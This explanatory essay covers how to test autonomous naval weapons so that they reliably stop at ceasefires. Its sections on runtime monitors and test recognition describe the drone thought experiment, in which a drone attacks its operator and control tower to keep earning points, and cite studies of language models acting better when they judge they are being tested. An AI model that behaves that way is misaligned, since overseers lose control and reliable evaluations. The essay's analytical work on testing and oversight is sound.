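When testers cannot check every input, they can test a sample. If a weapon fails to stop in a fraction p of ceasefires, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n trials produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

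| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one sea trial a day | Time at ten seconds per simulated trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | 3.5 days |

These trials cover only missed aborts. To rule out the same rate of false aborts, testers need another 30,000 trials in which the war is still going on. If one trial in the series fails, they need about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim.

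The trials also have to be independent. A developer could take 100 ceasefire notices, reword each one 300 times and report 30,000 successes. If the software handles every version of a notice in the same way, the developer has effectively run only 100 trials, which can rule out only failure rates of 3% or higher.

Even a perfect random sample measures only the average failure rate over the messages the testers drew. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the software report a ceasefire when there is none. A test with 30,000 random messages has about a 97% chance of missing that phrasing. An enemy who finds it, perhaps by practising on a similar model, can send it every time and make the weapon fail every time. In the public contest on hidden instructions, attackers succeeded in about 3% of their attempts, but a navy would reuse only the attempts that worked.

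Testers can attack the weapon themselves, which engineers call red-teaming. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If the attacks fail, testers know only that this team did not find a weakness in the time it had. They cannot calculate a failure rate from that, because an enemy will not choose attacks at random from the same set. Red-teaming is most useful for measuring how much effort it takes to fool the weapon. A weapon that withstood attacks by 20 skilled people for three months is probably harder to fool than one that failed on the first morning.

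Repairing a weakness changes the software, so the results of earlier trials no longer apply exactly. Repeated repairs can also overfit the software to its tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who keep tuning a weapon in one setting may make it worse in others, including settings that its training data covered. For example, a model adjusted until it handles every notice from the 2025 ceasefires could do badly on notices from the next ceasefire.

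Combat will not provide the missing trials. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports an October 2026 letter by Owen West and Max Strasiser about Project Agincourt, a Pentagon programme to adopt autonomous weapons faster. They wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems to expand. Combat performance is good evidence of whether a weapon hits its targets, but it offers few tests of whether the weapon stops at a ceasefire, because a war may have only one or two. If twenty submersibles with the same software all stop at one ceasefire, that is closer to one successful trial than to twenty.

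### What the Pentagon requires

The United States has published more detailed test requirements for autonomous weapons than most countries. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must give the same confidence that the weapon will stay within its limits of time and area, or end the engagement or consult an operator if it cannot.

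The directive's definition of failure covers most of the cases discussed so far. Its list of causes includes lost communications, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, as well as faulty software. Leys's submersible followed its orders exactly, but under this definition its missing satellite link could still count as the cause of a failure. The directive also allows some risk of unintended attacks, since it defines minimising failure as reducing them to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

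The Department of Defense directive requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives no numbers. It also does not mention ceasefires, so a commander who wants the weapon to stop for one has to build that into its limits before launch.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if, for example, the Pentagon expects substantially different enemy countermeasures than before. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against missiles, such as the Phalanx, do not need this review, though they still need testing. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The directive does not cover mines.

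Before the weapon is fielded, the three officials also have to confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. That helps when an enemy finds a new way to forge information, but each correction needs testing. A navy can repeat 30,000 simulated trials in a few days but cannot repeat years of sea trials, so it will test fast corrections mainly in simulation.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024), the test manual that accompanies the directive, covers deception in more detail. It requires testers to try evasion (deceiving a system into wrong results) and data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train or test it). Testers must combine live trials with simulation to safely explore how the weapon fails and how it performs when degraded, for example with damaged sensors or a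 lost link. They must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, which guards against the kind of overfitting that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe.

The 2024 manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intends to add both when test procedures mature. If a weapon uses a language model to judge whether a ceasefire report is genuine, its developer could follow every procedure in the manual and still have no approved way to test that part. The general requirements of Directive 3000.09 would still apply, including testing against realistic countermeasures.

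Oktenli, whose recovery rule makes a weapon regain its permissions slowly, argues in his Modern War Institute article that the Pentagon already requires tests under attack but has not yet made it standard to measure how a weapon's permissions change over time. He wants testers to plot what the weapon is permitted to do at each moment of an attack. The plot would show whether the weapon loses permission to fire when it should, whether it regains permission too early, and whether a pulsing jammer can switch that permission on and off. A test that records only hits and misses could overlook a weapon that wrongly regained permission while no target was in view.

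Some of these requirements may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but there is no public sign of a finished text, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. There is pressure for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting doctrine from April 2026 as saying that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

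Written requirements also need staff to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but an unmonitored weapon would be most exposed to forgeries that appear after testing.

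Wood argues that the purpose of testing is to find failures, and that developers who face public outrage over every failure will learn to hide them. He also writes that testing is never really complete, because adversaries keep looking for weaknesses. A test report with no failures could therefore mean that the weapon is good, that the test was too easy, or that the developer hid the failures.

### A component that can only block an attack

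Since nobody can prove much about a large neural network, engineers can put a small program called a runtime monitor between it and the trigger. The monitor checks the main system's actions while the weapon is operating. Similarly, a switch on a lift's doors cuts the motor while they are open, whatever the control computer commands.

In the submersible, the main system would propose an attack, and the monitor would check the timer, the area and any recall command. The submersible would fire only if the monitor allowed the attack, and the monitor would block it if any check failed. Because the monitor could never propose an attack, adding it could not cause one that would not otherwise have happened.

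Suppose the main system misses 2% of valid recall commands and the monitor misses one in 10,000. The weapon attacks after a recall only if both miss it, which happens at most once in 10,000 recalls, even if their errors tend to coincide. However, adding the monitor can also increase false aborts. If each system wrongly blocks 1% of justified attacks, together they block between 1% and 2%.

The monitor's checks are fixed, fully specified rules, so testers can prove that it applies them correctly even if they can prove nothing about the main system. That proof doesn't make the weapon safe if the main system can rewrite the monitor or reach the trigger by another route. It is therefore safest to run the monitor on a separate chip with its own link to the trigger.

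A monitor cannot judge whether a prose announcement is true or whether a sailor on deck is surrendering. It can check that the position estimate lies inside the permitted area, but if someone has spoofed the estimate, the weapon may be outside that area. A monitor that relies on the main system to classify the target will approve an attack on a hospital ship that the main system has labelled a cruiser.

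A monitor can limit the harm from a language model's bad judgement. If the monitor limits how long ceasefire reports can pause the weapon each day, testers can prove that forged news will never keep it idle for longer, whatever the language model does. They cannot prove that the weapon will stop for a real ceasefire when news reports are its only source of information about it.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on whether the weapon attacks or holds fire by default. Wood discusses a story an Air Force colonel told in 2023 about a drone that earned points for destroying air defences. In the story, the drone attacked its operator for vetoing strikes and, after being told not to, destroyed the control tower that relayed the vetoes. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel said it was a thought experiment. Destroying the tower would free the drone to attack if it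 continued by default, but if a monitor required a current go signal before each attack, the drone would lose its permission to fire and gain no points.

### When a model recognises a test

All these tests rely on the weapon behaving in use as it did in the test. A mechanical timer does, but language models can often distinguish tests from real use, and some behave better in situations they classify as tests.

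Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and conversations, drawn from 61 collections, came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92. This shows that a model can recognise many tests when asked, but not that it acts on that recognition.

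*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes training two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. For one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the models also reasoned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered how much the models' written reasoning discussed this possibility, the models took fewer covert actions if they identified the situation as a test and more if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests.

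The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. None of this work involved weapons. The models also wrote out long chains of reasoning, whereas a weapon's model might only answer "ceasefire" or "no ceasefire", which would give it fewer ways to act on a suspicion that it is being tested.

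A model could recognise a simulated ceasefire from features such as invented countries, tidy messages and a crisis that appears in no other news. Suppose it recognises 90% of the simulations and stops in 99% of those, but stops in only 80% of the cases it takes to be real. It will then stop in 97% of tests, but only 80% of the time in a war that it takes to be real. Running 30,000 trials would let testers estimate the 97% figure to within a fraction of a percentage point, but they would still not know the 80% figure.

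A model could also make the opposite error. If it had seen hundreds of fictional ceasefires in training, it might mistake a real one for another exercise and continue the attack. Payne's simulated crises involved fictional nuclear powers, so the models may have treated them as games. His finding that none of the models ever proposed a ceasefire is therefore harder to apply to a real war, but we can't tell from this whether they would have been more or less likely to stop in one.

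Testers can make it harder for the model to recognise a test by replaying recorded radio traffic and real news in the exact format that the weapon receives at sea. They can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. A difference indicates a problem, but matching results don't rule one out, because the model may have recognised both runs as tests. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns more generally that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. Closed rules largely avoid the problem of test recognition, because software that only compares a code with a stored value cannot recognise a test unless somebody has added a way to do so.

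### What an opponent could confirm

Even a well-tested recall command reassures only the side that tested it. In Leys's scenario, before signing a ceasefire, China would want to know that the submersibles could be stopped, but the United States would not want to show China how to stop them during the war. The UN talks provide no shared test because the final report left out the requirement that weapons be reliable.

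Digital signatures resolve part of this conflict. The owner signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. The submersible needs to carry only the public key, so a Chinese inspector could read that key and the whole checking program and still be unable to sign a recall command. Frankel's destruct code doesn't provide this protection, because anyone who reads the code stored in the missile can send it.

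The owner could also demonstrate a recall. China might choose five of the twenty submersibles at random and watch the United States stop them with signed commands. If five of the twenty secretly ignored recall commands, the sample would include at least one 81% of the time. If only one did, the sample would include it 25% of the time, even though one submersible was enough to wreck the talks.

A demonstration can also mislead inspectors if the software recognises the test and behaves differently during it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. A navy could hide a similar program in a submersible, or load different software after the inspectors had left. Inspectors could ask for a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if any part of the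 program changes, but the submersible would have to report it and could be programmed to report a false one. Seals and repeated inspections would help with submersibles in port, but not with those already at sea.

Some rules are also much safer to disclose than others.

| Rule for stopping | What the opponent could confirm | What it would learn for use in war |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on a signed recall command | That a valid command works | When and how the weapon listens, which helps with jamming |
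| Stops after 24 hours without contact | That the timer works | That 24 hours of jamming disarms the weapon |
| Stops on a fixed date | That the timer works | How long to keep its ships in port |
| Stops when its software finds a ceasefire in the news | How it responds to agreed sample reports | Which kinds of forgery are likely to work |

A signed notice could also solve the delivery problem that led to the cruiser's sinking. The United States could sign a statement that its submersibles must hold fire in a certain area for the next 24 hours and give it to the Chinese navy. The cruiser could then broadcast it by underwater sound. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so a link that carried 100 bits a second would send the signature in about five seconds. China could not forge or extend the notice, and if the talks collapsed, the protection would end within a day.

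The notice would depend on the submersible's clock, and designers would have to make sure that an old notice could not be reused. It might also conflict with Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which, according to Mondaq, calls for contract clauses to ensure that no adversary can disable a military AI system. A signed notice gives an adversary that power, though only for as long as the owner has agreed.

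Confirming how a weapon will behave while keeping its model secret is much harder when the weapon uses news reports. China could test the model thoroughly only if it had a copy, and with a copy it could practise forgeries until one worked. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can show how a hidden program responds to a given message without revealing the program. For large models, these proofs are still slow and need a lot of computing power. They would also cover only the messages that the two sides had agreed to try, and an enemy planning a forgery would send a different one.
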